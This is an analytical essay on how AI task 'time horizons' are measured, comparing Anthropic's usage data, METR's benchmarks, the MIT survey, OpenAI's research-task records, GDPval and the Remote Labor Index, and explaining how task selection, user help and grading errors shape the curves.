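*The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues, 2026) draws on samples of one million Claude.ai conversations and one million records from Anthropic's application programming interface (API). Both samples date from 13 to 20 November 2025, when most people were using Claude Sonnet 4.5.

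To protect users' privacy, the researchers had Claude read the transcripts for them, match each one to an O*NET task, and judge how long the task would take a person and whether it was completed successfully.

By Claude's estimates, the work in the average Claude.ai conversation would have taken a person 3.1 hours, and 67% of conversations succeeded. The work in the average API record would have taken 1.7 hours, and 49% of records succeeded. Computer and mathematical tasks made up about half of API use and about a third of Claude.ai use.

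An API record contains only one prompt and one response, because requests arrive with nothing to link them to earlier ones. Some records come from the middle of a longer exchange, so Claude may have marked a single step as a failure in a job it went on to finish.

### Three horizons for one model

In the API data, success fell from about 60% on tasks of less than an hour to about 45% on tasks of five hours or more. That is roughly a tenfold increase in human time, so the slope is about −0.6, between the −0.27 that Mertens and colleagues found on their own tasks and the −1.08 they found on METR's. The fitted line crosses 50% at 3.5 hours. On Claude.ai, success fell much more slowly, and Appel and colleagues had to extrapolate to about 19 hours to reach 50%.

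| | METR | Anthropic, API | Anthropic, Claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon of Claude Sonnet 4.5 | about 2 hours | 3.5 hours | about 19 hours |
| Tasks | fixed set, mostly software | requests, mostly from businesses | conversations, mostly with individuals |
| Human help | none | not visible in a single record | replies and corrections |
| Judge of success | a program | Claude | Claude |
| Success on a 3.5-hour task | about 40% | 50% | about 67% |

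The last row is a rough calculation that assumes a slope of −2 for METR's curve, as in the earlier examples, and a Claude.ai line that passes through the average conversation. Under these assumptions, a 17-percentage-point gap between the API and Claude.ai becomes a fivefold difference in horizon, because the Claude.ai line falls by only about one point per hour.

Appel and colleagues fitted both of Anthropic's straight lines to averages for O*NET tasks, not to individual conversations. For each task with at least 100 conversations, they averaged the human time and the success rate. A single O*NET task can cover very different amounts of work. "Debugging" might mean correcting one small error or reorganising a company's entire code. If Claude does well on the first and badly on the second, the average hides the difference. The lines show only whether Claude succeeds less often, on average,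 at the kinds of work that take people longer on average.

The API line also seems to overestimate success on the typical request. At 1.7 hours, the average length of an API record, it gives a success rate of about 55%, compared with the 49% that Claude recorded. This may be because the most common tasks are harder than their length suggests. Correcting errors in software accounts for one API record in ten. On Claude.ai, software requests take about as long as the average conversation (3.3 hours) but succeed only 61% of the time.

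The 19-hour figure is even less secure, because it depends on extending a line beyond most of the data. Appel and colleagues fitted a straight line to success rates against hours, which implies success rates of about 69% at 1 hour and 65% at 5 hours. METR instead fits a logistic curve to the logarithm of task time. A curve of that kind through the same two points would not reach 50% until roughly 1,000 hours, or half a working year. The data support the claim that success on Claude.ai falls slowly as tasks get longer, but they are weak evidence of where it reaches 50%.

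### What users contribute

Appel and colleagues suggest that a conversation breaks a complex task into smaller steps and lets the user correct Claude after each one. Suppose a task has ten steps, Claude gets each one right 93% of the time, and any error spoils the result. Working alone, Claude completes 48% of such tasks. If the user catches half the errors in time for Claude to fix them, each step goes right 96.5% of the time and the success rate rises to 70%. For twenty-step tasks, it rises from 23% to 49%. In this example, the user's help doubles the length of task that Claude completes about half the time.

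Users also decide which tasks to bring, and according to Appel and colleagues, their choice depends on what they think will work, how much effort it takes to set up the problem and how much time they would save. If users don't bring the tasks they expect Claude to fail, the success rate overstates how often Claude would succeed across all their work. Benchmark designers select tasks too, but they don't usually choose the ones they expect a model to pass.

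Selection could make the curve either flatter or steeper. Claude estimated that the average Claude.ai conversation took users about 15 minutes and covered 3.1 hours of human work. Attempting a task like that saves time on average if the chance of success is above about 8%. For a half-hour task that also takes 15 minutes with Claude, the chance would have to be over 50%. People therefore have good reason to try long tasks even when Claude is likely to fail, which would make the curve steeper. But they may bring only the long tasks they have already seen Claude do well, which would make it flatter. The transcripts can't show which effect is larger because they leave out the tasks people didn't bring to Claude.

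There is better evidence that success depends on who is using the model. *Learning curves* (Anthropic, 2026) studied conversations from February 2026 and found that people who had signed up at least six months earlier succeeded about 5 percentage points more often than newer users. The gap was about 3 points among requests of the same narrow type, and about 4 after also controlling for factors such as the model, purpose and country. If success falls by one point for each additional hour of task length, a 4-point gap changes the horizon by about four hours.

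These users may have learned to get more out of Claude. They also tended to bring more complex work, so easier tasks probably don't explain the gap. But people who got poor results may have stopped using Claude, which would make those who stayed seem to have learned more than they did.

### Why a better model might not raise the curve

A model that succeeds more often at tasks of every length gets a higher success-rate curve on a fixed task set. The improvement can disappear in usage data, because users may give a better model harder versions of the same tasks.

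Suppose programmers have routine bugs and obscure ones, and both kinds take a person two hours to fix. An old model fixes 80% of the routine bugs and 30% of the obscure ones. If 70% of the requests are routine, it succeeds 65% of the time. A new model fixes 90% of the routine bugs and 50% of the obscure ones, so programmers send it more obscure bugs, and the routine share drops to 35%. The new model is better at both kinds of bugs, but it succeeds only 64% of the time overall, so its point on the graph is slightly lower.

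Users already match models to tasks. In the February data, paying Claude.ai users chose Opus, Anthropic's most capable class of model, for 55% of computer and mathematical tasks and 45% of educational ones. Its share also rose with the typical wage for the work, and this pattern was about twice as strong on the API. If better-paid work is harder for AI, a simple comparison of success rates between models would make Opus look weaker than it is.

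The mix of tasks can also become easier. Between November and February, personal conversations rose from 35% to 42% of Claude.ai use, partly because more casual users signed up, and the average time a human would need to do a task fell by about 2 minutes. Anthropic released Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 during the same period, so any rise in success could come from simpler requests, better models, or both. Separating the two effects would require giving old and new models the same requests, as a benchmark does.

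### The value of measuring real use

For someone who wants to know how AI affects work now, the tasks people delegate to it matter more than the ones they don't. Claude's inability to do a job does no harm if nobody gives it that job. A user who had to correct Claude twice to get a task done still has the finished work. Appel and colleagues call their result an effective task horizon and present it alongside METR's measure of what models can do on their own. Their measure covers much more than software, since the Claude.ai sample contains more than 3,000 O*NET tasks. It also includes the follow-up questions and changes of direction that the MIT survey left out.

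Economists also need success rates from real use to estimate productivity. Appel and colleagues calculated from time savings alone that widespread use of AI could add 1.8 percentage points a year to US labour productivity growth over the next decade. When they multiplied the savings on each task by its success rate, the estimate fell to 1.2 points with the Claude.ai data and 1.0 with the API data. Success rates on prepared tasks would be a poor substitute, because the savings come from the requests people make.

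The same features make the measure a poor guide to what the model can do by itself. The 19-hour horizon describes Claude working with people who chose suitable tasks and steered it through them. An employer who picked 19-hour tasks at random and had Claude do them without help should expect it to succeed less than half the time.

The grading is a more basic weakness. Sonnet 4.5 did most of the work in the sample and also judged whether that work had succeeded, so it could easily miss mistakes when grading that it had missed when writing. Long answers have more room for undetected mistakes, so the true curve may be steeper than the measured one. Many transcripts also end before anyone has run the code or sent the report to a client.

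Appel and colleagues checked the grading by comparing Claude's judgements with a human researcher's on a small set of Claude.ai conversations whose users had sent feedback. For the API, they used internal and artificial examples. Claude's answers to a simple question about success matched the human ratings better than its answers to a more elaborate one. They acknowledge that these examples don't fully represent real use and claim only that the measures are directionally accurate.

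That is enough to support the finding that longer tasks succeed less often. A 50% horizon needs stronger evidence because it depends on the exact success rate. If Claude's marking overstated success by 5 percentage points at every task length, correcting it would lower the Claude.ai horizon from 19 hours to about 14.

### Later reports

In January, Anthropic promised to track the horizon in further reports. *Learning curves*, published in March, uses the same measure of success to compare users, but neither its main text nor that of the June report gives a new success-duration curve. In the June report, Anthropic (2026) explained that chat transcripts no longer fully capture how people use AI. Sessions increasingly consist of long tasks that Claude carries out by itself, so the company changed how it collects data. In mid-November 2026, Anthropic's page for the index still gave 26 June as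 the date of its last update. The horizons of 3.5 and 19 hours describe one week in November 2025, before the release of the models that reached 12 and 16 hours on METR's tasks.

A new curve might not be comparable with the old one. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, splits its work into smaller API calls, and Anthropic classifies each call as a separate task. A week-long project could therefore appear in the API data as many short tasks, and the data wouldn't show whether the whole project succeeded.

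People also give Claude Code less help. In Anthropic's chat and Cowork products, the median conversation that produces a blog post or article has 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that does so has one human prompt. If more work moves to tools like Claude Code, Claude's horizon in real use could get shorter even as the model improves, because fewer people would correct it along the way.

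## Which tasks are in the sample

The curve relating AI success to task duration is four times as steep for METR's data as for the MIT survey. The simplest explanation would be that the two groups tested AI on different tasks, and a hypothetical example shows how large that effect could be.

A model's success rate can fall as tasks get longer even if length causes none of the failures, because the mix of tasks can change with length. Suppose a model succeeds at routine drafting 90% of the time and at finding a hidden bug 20% of the time, regardless of task length. In one task set, drafting makes up 90% of the 5-minute tasks and 10% of the 8-hour ones, and bug-finding makes up the rest. The model then succeeds on 83% of the short tasks and 27% of the long ones, a slope of about −1.3 in log-odds per tenfold increase in length. In another task set, half the tasks at every length are drafting,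 so the model succeeds 55% of the time at every length.

The mix of task types can also hide a real effect of task length. Suppose that as tasks lengthen from 5 minutes to 8 hours, a model's success rate falls from 95% to 80% on drafting and from 50% to 10% on bug hunting. If drafting makes up a third of the short tasks and four-fifths of the long ones, the model succeeds on 65% of the short tasks and 66% of the long ones.

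If an employer's long jobs are mostly bug hunting, the steep curve in the first task set is useful because the length of those jobs predicts success well. But the same curve would mislead an employer with a different mix of work, and long chains of steps can't explain it.

### The range of lengths

METR's SWAA tasks take a person only seconds, and recent models rarely fail them. O*NET contains no tasks that short. Such easy tasks keep the fitted success rate close to 100% at the short end of the curve, so they could make METR's curve steeper than one fitted to tasks that start at a few minutes.

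Mertens and colleagues checked this by refitting METR's data without the shortest tasks. The slope moved only from −1.08 to −0.99, which closes about a ninth of the gap. They don't say which tasks they removed or how precise the new estimate is, but METR's own analysis supports their result, since leaving out the SWAA tasks changes METR's horizons by less than 10%.

The two task sets also overlap in task length, from a few minutes to about 30 hours. Success in the MIT survey falls in almost a straight line across its whole range, without the steep section expected from METR's curve. The difference in the range of lengths therefore explains little of the disagreement.

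### The kind of work

O*NET groups occupations into job families, and Mertens and colleagues fitted a separate curve for each of 22 families. The table gives six of them. The last column is a 95% range calculated from the published standard errors.

| Job family | Average human time | Success rate | Slope | 95% range of slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal care and service | 2.9 hours | 65.5% | −0.39 | −0.61 to −0.17 |
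| Computer and mathematical | 20.2 hours | 55.6% | −0.29 | −0.41 to −0.17 |
| Management | 16.8 hours | 56.0% | −0.28 | −0.40 to −0.16 |
| Office and administrative support | 3.2 hours | 63.9% | −0.14 | −0.28 to 0.00 |
| Healthcare practitioners and technical | 3.8 hours | 64.9% | −0.06 | −0.20 to 0.08 |
| Legal | 10.1 hours | 49.8% | 0.07 | −0.32 to 0.46 |

Success clearly falls with task length in 11 of the 22 families. In the other 11, the slope is statistically indistinguishable from zero, but most of these families have few ratings. Legal work has only 600, so its curve could fall as steeply as computing's or could rise. Healthcare practitioners have 5,235, enough to rule out a slope like computing's, so they are the best evidence that the slope really differs between occupations.

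The effect in the invented example also appears in these results. Weighting each family's slope by its number of ratings gives an average of about −0.18, compared with −0.27 for all the tasks together. Roughly a third of the survey's slope therefore seems to come from the mix of occupations, because longer tasks come more often from occupations in which AI does worse anyway. For example, computing tasks take about 20 hours on average and have a 56% success rate, while healthcare support tasks take 1.3 hours and have a 68% success rate. Correcting for this mix flattens the MIT curve and widens the gap with METR.

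METR's curve could contain a similar effect, since its shortest tasks differ in kind from its longest. But METR's focus on software cannot by itself explain the steep curve, because the MIT computing tasks would then produce a steep curve too, and their slope is only −0.29. Even the steep end of the range for that slope, −0.41, is less than half as steep as the slope of METR's data.

Two tasks from the same occupation can differ greatly. A programmer in the MIT survey might have rated a written plan for testing a program, whereas METR's agents have to make a program work. Mertens and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to such differences. They describe METR's tasks as relatively deterministic, such as finding a subtle bug or implementing a known algorithm, while many of theirs have several acceptable answers. A plan with one weak paragraph may still be usable, but one wrong line can stop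 a program from running. Their explanation is plausible, though it combines the nature of the task with how someone judges the result, and the survey can't separate the two.

### Horizons on other benchmarks

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, from July 2025, applies the horizon method to nine existing benchmarks. METR collected public scores rather than running new tests, and matched them with human times, some measured and others only estimated. It fitted both a horizon and a slope for benchmarks that reported results by task or difficulty level. For those with only an overall score, it assumed the average slope on its own tasks, about −2 for a tenfold increase in human time.

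Models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes or more on scientific questions, mathematics contests, competitive programming and METR's own software tasks. Their horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter in visual computer use, where a model operates ordinary programs or websites. One of these computer-use results comes from OSWorld, a benchmark of simple tasks. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, people scored about 73% on OSWorld and typically took 112 seconds per task, while the best systems of spring 2025 scored a little over 40%. If every task took 112 seconds and the slope were −2, a score of 42% would imply a horizon of about 77 seconds.

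So a model could have a horizon of more than an hour on one kind of computer work and about a minute on another. Poor mouse control may explain some of this difference. OSWorld's developers found inaccurate clicks in more than three-quarters of the 550 failures they examined. METR notes that this might not account for the similarly poor results on WebArena, where models can read a page's underlying text. These figures describe early 2025, and METR found that horizons in computer use were roughly two years behind those in software but growing about as fast.

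Chess is an extreme case in the other direction. Epoch AI cites a calculation by researcher Tamay Besiroglu, based on a speculative link between chess ratings and thinking time, in which chess programs already had time horizons of hours or days in the early 1990s. A forecast of office automation based on that result would have been badly wrong.

METR's comparison can't show how common steep curves are, because METR selected benchmarks partly by their slopes. It excluded a benchmark from the main analysis if most models had a slope flatter than 0.25 per doubling of task length, or about 0.83 per tenfold increase. This would have excluded the MIT survey. The rule is reasonable, because a horizon means little when length barely affects success. But it also means that METR's finding of rapid growth in every field it examined applies only to fields where a horizon is meaningful.

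METR excluded video benchmarks, among others. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly on videos shorter than 2 minutes and 67.4% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes, so its horizon would have been over 1,000 minutes. METR also ran a smaller model on 3,000 questions about videos in which someone had marked the relevant passages. Its success rate fell by less than one percentage point each time the relevant passage doubled in length, a change too small to distinguish from zero. METR suspects that a longer video doesn't add many steps, because the questions stay about the same length. This result fits the theory that length matters only when it adds steps that depend on one another. But it is weak evidence about work, because the length of a video isn't the time a person needs to answer a question about it.

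Competitive programming shows the opposite pattern. On the LiveCodeBench benchmark, success fell much more steeply as tasks got longer than it did on METR's own tasks. METR had assumed that easy, medium and hard problems take about 8, 20 and 40 minutes. The slopes would match only if hard problems took about 40 times as long as easy ones, which METR considers unlikely. The hard problems are probably harder for reasons other than length, such as needing a cleverer idea. As in the example of the hidden bug, the slope partly reflects a difference in the kind of problem.

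In SWE-Lancer, the price of a job did not predict o1's success. This is more troubling for METR because the benchmark's freelance software jobs are close to the work METR set out to measure. METR recommends reporting a model's earnings or average score on SWE-Lancer instead of calculating a horizon.

The missing relationship in SWE-Lancer's results makes it unsafe to assume that METR's steep curve holds for all software work, let alone other occupations. Length may still matter, because a price can also reflect urgency or the value of a feature to the client, and such a noisy substitute for hours would hide some of the effect of length.

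### A few long tasks

The choice of tasks affects a model's horizon most where tasks are scarce, as METR's long ones are. Instructions and solutions are public for 34 tasks in METR's revised set, including all five RE-Bench machine learning problems. When METR recalculated its results without these tasks, the 50% horizons of most models moved by 5% to 10%, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

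Removing 15% of the tasks shortened this model's horizon by 40%. At METR's recent doubling time of 89 days, that equals about two months of progress. Almost all of the change came from RE-Bench. The previous model, Opus 4.5, failed every attempt at one of the five problems and passed three others a quarter to half of the time. Opus 4.6 passed three of these four every time and the fourth in 86% of attempts.

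A model that had seen the solutions in training could produce this pattern. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR ran simple checks and found no sign that Opus 4.6 had memorised them. Opus 4.6 also does well on other problems that involve making a program faster or more accurate, which is what RE-Bench tests. METR concluded that the scores were probably genuine and that the episode shows how much a few tasks can affect a horizon.

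If the scores are genuine, the difference between 7 and 12 hours depends on how much of the long work in the sample is optimisation. A set with more long debugging jobs might have given a different result. METR considers its choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than its choice of statistical model, and its confidence intervals often extend by a factor of two in each direction. METR calculates those intervals by resampling its existing tasks, so they can reflect the effect of having fewer optimisation problems but not how a model would do on a kind of work missing from the set.

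### How researchers screen tasks

Neither group drew its tasks at random from all the work people do. In a METR note, Thomas Kwa writes that METR, like most benchmark developers, mostly makes tasks that models cannot do yet but may be able to do in one or two years. Designers will find such tasks mainly among the longer ones, and they have little reason to include long tasks that models already do well. In the invented example, they would fill the long end of the set with bug hunting, which would make the curve steeper than it would be for all software work.

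This practice also affects measured progress. If designers correctly guess which tasks models will soon be able to do, scores will rise quickly after the benchmark appears. In its comparison of benchmarks, METR suggests that developers may favour fields where they expect rapid improvement.

The MIT screen, which kept only tasks where GPT-4 predicted AI would save time, has the opposite effect. If GPT-4 had rejected bug hunting, only drafting would remain, and the survey would find 90% success at every length. Most O*NET tasks passed the screen, so the real effect is probably much smaller. The later requirement that every instance be self-contained may have removed more of the hard long tasks.

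The two screens could account for part of the gap. METR's designers passed over long software jobs that they considered too easy, which tends to remove successes on long tasks, while the MIT screen rejected long office tasks in a way that tends to remove failures. The size of this effect is unknown, and measuring it would require testing models on those excluded tasks.

Both groups also leave out much of the context that people rely on at work. Epoch AI asks why AI has not taken over email, since most messages take far less than an hour to write. An assistant answering an email about a possible job would need to know whether the recipient wanted the job and when they were free, and an assistant following up on a conversation would need to know what was said. METR's tasks and the MIT instances provide the necessary information in advance, so both curves are likely to overstate success on the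 same tasks in an ordinary workplace. The missing context could explain why one curve is steep and the other flat only if one group's long tasks lost more of it than the other's.

### Witkin's objection

Nathan Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR's tasks are too contrived to provide much evidence about AI's effect on work. He bases much of this argument on METR's own list of ways the tasks differ from real jobs. According to the list, a program can score every task, and no other people or AI agents take part. Resources seldom run short, one mistake seldom ruins the result, and the environment changes little unless the model changes it.

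METR scored its tasks on 16 features to measure how messy they were. No model in its first study succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half. Since these tasks are closer to real software work, Witkin thinks this should have been METR's headline result.

A success rate on messy tasks would have given readers a more modest picture of the models of early 2025. It would not have shown how fast models were improving, though, and the trend was similar on messier and cleaner tasks. METR's sample has few tasks in which a single mistake can ruin the result, which may make its curve of success against task length too flat. If a single error ruins a real project more often than it ruins one of METR's tasks, success on real projects should fall faster with length.

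Witkin also suspects that models have learned some answers in training. He identified 35 of the 46 task families that METR took from its HCAST collection, and found that in 11 of them the tasks had public solutions, while in another ten the tasks were public but the solutions weren't. When METR recalculated its results without public tasks, most models' horizons hardly moved, which partly addresses this concern. But METR counted only 28 of the 157 HCAST tasks in its revised set as public, a smaller share than Witkin's count of families suggests, so some of the tasks it treated as private may resemble material that models have seen.

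Witkin also rejects the defence that the trend would survive errors in the horizons, because that defence holds only if the errors affect all tasks equally. Public solutions would raise success on some tasks and leave others unchanged, which could alter the trend as well as the level. His logic is right, but he doesn't show that the distortion is large enough to create most of the long-run trend. His objection is stronger against the acceleration since 2024, which is less certain.

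One reader commented on the article that the graph clearly contains some information and that critics should predict where it will fail. The reader also cited METR's comparison of benchmarks as evidence that the trend extends beyond software. That comparison can't fully resolve Witkin's objection, because everything in it except self-driving is also a benchmark. METR expects benchmarks to be easier than real work in the same field, because developers can run and score them cheaply and so can train models on similar problems.

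### Real research tasks at OpenAI

Records of work inside AI companies offer a more direct test of realism. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), released on 18 November, covers tasks that the company's researchers gave to coding agents. A task counts as a success if the agent finished it without human intervention. TechRadar's summary of the results, *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, gives success rates for two ranges of human completion time.

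The first two rows of the table contain these rates. The other rows are rough calculations from a logistic curve drawn through two points, one for each band at its middle length (2.8 and 5.7 hours).

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on 2- to 4-hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
| Success on 4- to 8-hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
| Slope | −2.3 | −1.5 |
| 50% horizon | about 50 minutes | about 2 hours 15 minutes |
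| 80% horizon | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

One slope is steeper than METR's average for individual models and the other is shallower, but both are far steeper than the MIT survey's. This suggests that artificial tasks alone do not explain why METR's curve is steep. Two points cannot establish the shape of a whole curve, but a fall from 46% to 35% when the time a task takes humans doubles is hard to reconcile with a flat one.

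The evidence for Witkin's criticism is stronger on the level of success. In October, OpenAI's agents finished fewer than half of the 2- to 4-hour tasks by themselves, while METR had measured a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 earlier in the year. The comparison is loose because OpenAI's researchers may estimate human time differently from METR. Still, a large gap would be unsurprising if ordinary research is messier than METR's tasks.

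The kind of task also makes a large difference at OpenAI. Agents succeeded on 79% of requests to monitor a training run but only 25% of requests to write code for the systems that serve models to users. Between August and October, they succeeded on 69% of communication tasks, 58% of analytical tasks and 43% of tasks that involved building research infrastructure. If researchers' longer requests are more often for infrastructure than for monitoring, the mix of tasks explains part of the steep drop in success as requests get longer, as it did with drafting and bug hunting. Success rates by length within each category would show how much.

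### Pace on different task sets

Estimates of how quickly AI is improving also depend on the tasks. METR's 89-day doubling time since 2024 falls within the range it found on other benchmarks, where most software, mathematics and science horizons doubled every two to six months. On one set of mathematics contest problems, the horizon doubled about every three months. The horizon for Tesla's self-driving system, which METR measured as the distance between human interventions, took about 20 months to double. The MIT survey's doubling time isn't comparable with these because the survey's slope is flat.

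Self-driving has progressed slowly, which is a reason for caution about extending the software trend to physical work. However, the self-driving data come from volunteers' records for only one company, Tesla, and METR believes Waymo was probably far ahead of it. Visual computer use better supports the view that the trend will spread, because its time horizon started much shorter than software's but grew at a similar rate.

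OpenAI's research tasks have produced the sharpest disagreement about the pace of progress. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Ramez Naam examined an earlier set of OpenAI's figures in September and put the company's 80% horizon at roughly 15 minutes for January to July 2026. He noted that July's results were similar to the average for the period. On this reading, seven months of new models had brought almost no progress. On METR's tasks, by contrast, Claude Mythos Preview had an 80% horizon of about 3 hours.

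In November, after OpenAI had released more data, Naam revised the earlier finding that the 80% horizon was flat. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he reports that it grew between June and October, but far more slowly than extrapolations of METR's trend predict. He now puts it at about 16 minutes, after adjusting upward for unclear or impossible requests and for faults in the agents' tools. A similar chart from Google gives about 9 minutes.

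Much of this apparent stagnation comes from the choice of an 80% success rate. Calculated from OpenAI's two bands, the 80% horizon rises by about a quarter between March and October, while the 50% horizon grows 2.6-fold. The 50% horizon therefore doubles roughly every five months, which is within the range METR found on other benchmarks. The curve of success rate against task length became flatter because success improved more on long tasks than a constant slope would imply.

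Short tasks may also fail for reasons that have little to do with length. Naam found that between January and July, OpenAI's agents completed only 86% of tasks shorter than 15 minutes without help. If unclear instructions and broken tools cause many of these failures, a model could get much better at long projects and still have an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes. Naam's figure is more useful for deciding whether to leave agents unsupervised, since they would need to complete many tasks in a row, but it is a poor guide to how fast they are improving at longer work.

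These records have the same weakness as Anthropic's usage data, because researchers choose which tasks to give the agents. OpenAI cautions that changes in delegation may explain part of the improvement, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026). But OpenAI's September report, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), describes agents as handling increasingly complex tasks over the year, which could instead make the records understate the improvement.

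## What counts as success and how the AI is run

METR and MIT FutureTech could have tested the same tasks and still drawn different curves, because they define success differently. METR uses a program to score its agents' work. In the MIT survey, a worker judges whether a manager would accept the AI's answers without edits. In the data on Claude's use, Claude itself judges the transcripts.

Each grading method misses different faults. A grading program checks only what its author thought to check, so it can pass code that works but no colleague could maintain. A worker may notice a missing step but not test a formula. A model reading a transcript rarely has information about what happened when someone used the result. These mistakes can shift the whole curve up or down and can change its slope.

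### What grading errors do to a curve

Suppose a model truly succeeds on 95% of short tasks and 5% of long ones, and the grader passes 30% of failures and rejects 20% of successes. Out of 100 short tasks, the grader passes 76 of the 95 successes and 1.5 of the 5 failures, so the measured success rate is 77.5%. The same calculation for the long tasks gives 32.5%.

The measured log-odds fall by 1.97 between the short and long tasks, but the true log-odds fall by 5.89. If the long tasks take people a hundred times as long, the measured slope is about −1 per tenfold increase in task length, and the true slope is about −2.9. The grader's errors reduce the slope to a third of its true value, even though its error rates are the same on short and long tasks.

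The general formula is:

measured success = f + (1 − f − r) × true success

where f is the share of failures the grader passes and r is the share of successes it rejects. In the example, the measured rate can't fall below 30% or rise above 80%, however good or bad the model is. The distortion is greatest near those limits. For tasks with a true success rate of around 50%, the same errors cut the slope only to about half.

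The econometrics paper *Misclassification of the Dependent Variable in a Discrete-Response Setting* (Hausman, Abrevaya and Scott-Morton, 1998) shows that misclassified outcomes bias the estimates of a logistic model even when the errors are unrelated to the explanatory variable, which here is human time. Random errors in a quantity such as dollars earned tend to cancel out, leaving the slope of a straight line unbiased. With a yes-or-no outcome, an error can only turn a failure into a success or a success into a failure, so errors push low success rates up and high ones down.

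### Grading errors in the MIT survey

Mertens and colleagues acknowledge that judging only the final text may add noise. Their main curve depends on whether each rating reaches 7, so noise moves some answers across that threshold in both directions and flattens the curve. They consider noise unlikely to bias their estimates materially, which would be reasonable if they had fitted a straight line to the ratings from 1 to 9.

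Their fitted success rate falls from 70% on 5-minute tasks to 53% on 40-hour tasks. If raters made the errors in the example above, the true rates would be 79% and 45%, and the true slope would be about −0.57. That would close more than a third of the gap between their fitted slope and the slope of −1.08 for METR's data.

The survey's results also limit how often raters could have made mistakes, assuming their error rates were the same at every task length. The leading models of late 2025 reached 80% on 5-minute tasks, so raters can't have rejected more than about 20% of good answers. The leading models of mid-2024 scored 44% on 5-day tasks, so raters can't have passed more than about 44% of bad answers. Even with both error rates at these limits, the corrected slope is only about −0.76, so grading errors of this kind could explain part of the gap but not all of it.

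Rating errors that become more common on longer tasks are more worrying. A rater can check a restaurant bill by adding it up, but the flaws in a nine-month training programme may not show until a company runs it. Suppose raters made no mistakes on 5-minute tasks but passed 40% of the failed attempts on 40-hour tasks. Then a true fall in the success rate from 70% to 21% would appear as the survey's fall from 70% to 53%, and the true slope would be −0.80.

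Almost every answer in the survey has only one rating, so we can't tell how often two workers would agree. Each rater also scored five answers to the same task. A rater who partly compared the answers might give the best one a high score even if all five were poor, which would hide differences between easy and hard tasks. The scale's descriptions should limit this effect because they refer to edits and to the quality of an average worker.

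Generous rating is unlikely to explain the flat curve in Mertens and colleagues' study. If raters had given 7s to weak work, the curve should be steeper at stricter thresholds, but the slope is −0.27 for ratings of at least 7, −0.26 for at least 8 and −0.21 for 9. This check can't rule out random errors, because they would affect all three thresholds.

Answer order explains little of the flatness. The slopes for fixed and random order (−0.36 and −0.24) differ by about three standard errors, too much to attribute to chance. But when Mertens and colleagues corrected for position, the overall slope changed only from −0.269 to −0.263.

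Constant grading errors shrink the measured yearly rise in success rate by about the same proportion as they shrink the slope, so they barely change the doubling time.

### Whether 700 words can stand for a week of work

Even perfect grading doesn't show whether an answer covers as much work as the human time implies. Mertens and colleagues instructed GPT-5 to write scenarios that someone could answer well in no more than three pages, and they limited the models' answers to 700 words. The examples they print suggest that some of these answers cover much less work than the human time implies.

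In one scenario, a tutor has to outline how they would help a student during a 30-minute video call. The reported human time of 30 minutes matches the length of the call, but the answer is only a plan for it. Another scenario, with a human time of 4 hours, requires a presentation of 10 to 12 slides. A model that returns only text can write the words for the slides, but it can't lay them out or check how they look.

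A third scenario asks an IT administrator to design a training session for 25 people, with a quick-reference guide and a short quiz. The paper's example of a good answer tells the trainer to hand out links to a guide and a quiz, but it includes neither. A manager might accept it as a plan, but the trainer would still have to write both documents.

Mertens and colleagues think the word limit hurts performance on long tasks most. That depends on raters marking answers down for what the model left out to stay within the limit. If raters instead accepted a good plan, success on a task reported to take days is better evidence that a model can plan the work than that it can do it.

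### GDPval and the Remote Labor Index

Two benchmarks avoid this problem by asking for finished work, and their headline results are even further apart than METR's and MIT's. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tested models on tasks from 44 occupations in the nine largest sectors of the US economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work. Other experts in the same occupation then compared unlabelled deliverables from the AI and a professional.

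*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses 240 projects, most of which freelancers had already completed for clients. An agent receives the client's brief and files and must return everything specified in the brief. Three evaluators compare the agent's work with the freelancer's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
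|---|---|---|
| Typical work | research, reports, spreadsheets | design, 3D models, video, audio |
| Median human time | 5 hours (on the 220 tasks graded) | 11.5 hours |
| Average time to judge | over an hour | 11 minutes |
| Test of success | at least as good as the professional's work | at least as good, and acceptable to a reasonable client |
| Best score at launch | 47.6% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 2.5% (Manus, an AI agent product) |
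| Best later score | 74% (GPT-5.2 Pro, by February 2026) | 15.8% (Claude Fable 5, July 2026) |
| Success as tasks get longer | falls | flat or slightly rising |

The later GDPval score comes from Brand and Burnham (2026), *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, which compares several such benchmarks. The later Remote Labor Index score comes from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Import AI (2026) and The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* both give that score as 16.1%, which differs from the Center's figure by less than one project.

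The choice of models doesn't explain the gap, since GPT-5 had a win rate of 39% on GDPval but completed only 1.7% of the freelance projects. Task length can't explain much of it either. With a slope of −2, going from 5 hours to 11.5 would lower a success rate of 48% to about 31%, still far above 2.5%. Brand and Burnham also describe APEX-Agents, whose banking, consulting and law tasks take people about 2 hours on average. The best score there was 30% when the best on GDPval was 74%, even though GDPval's tasks take longer.

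The kind of work matters more. Most GDPval tasks involve research and writing, which language models do well. The freelance projects need software for drawing, modelling or editing, and often the ability to see or hear the result. Mazeika and colleagues reviewed about 400 evaluations and found that 36% of the deliverables were incomplete and 18% had corrupted or unusable files. One video lasted 8 seconds when the client had asked for 8 minutes. The few successes came mostly from audio, images, writing and web data, including some charts that needed only code.

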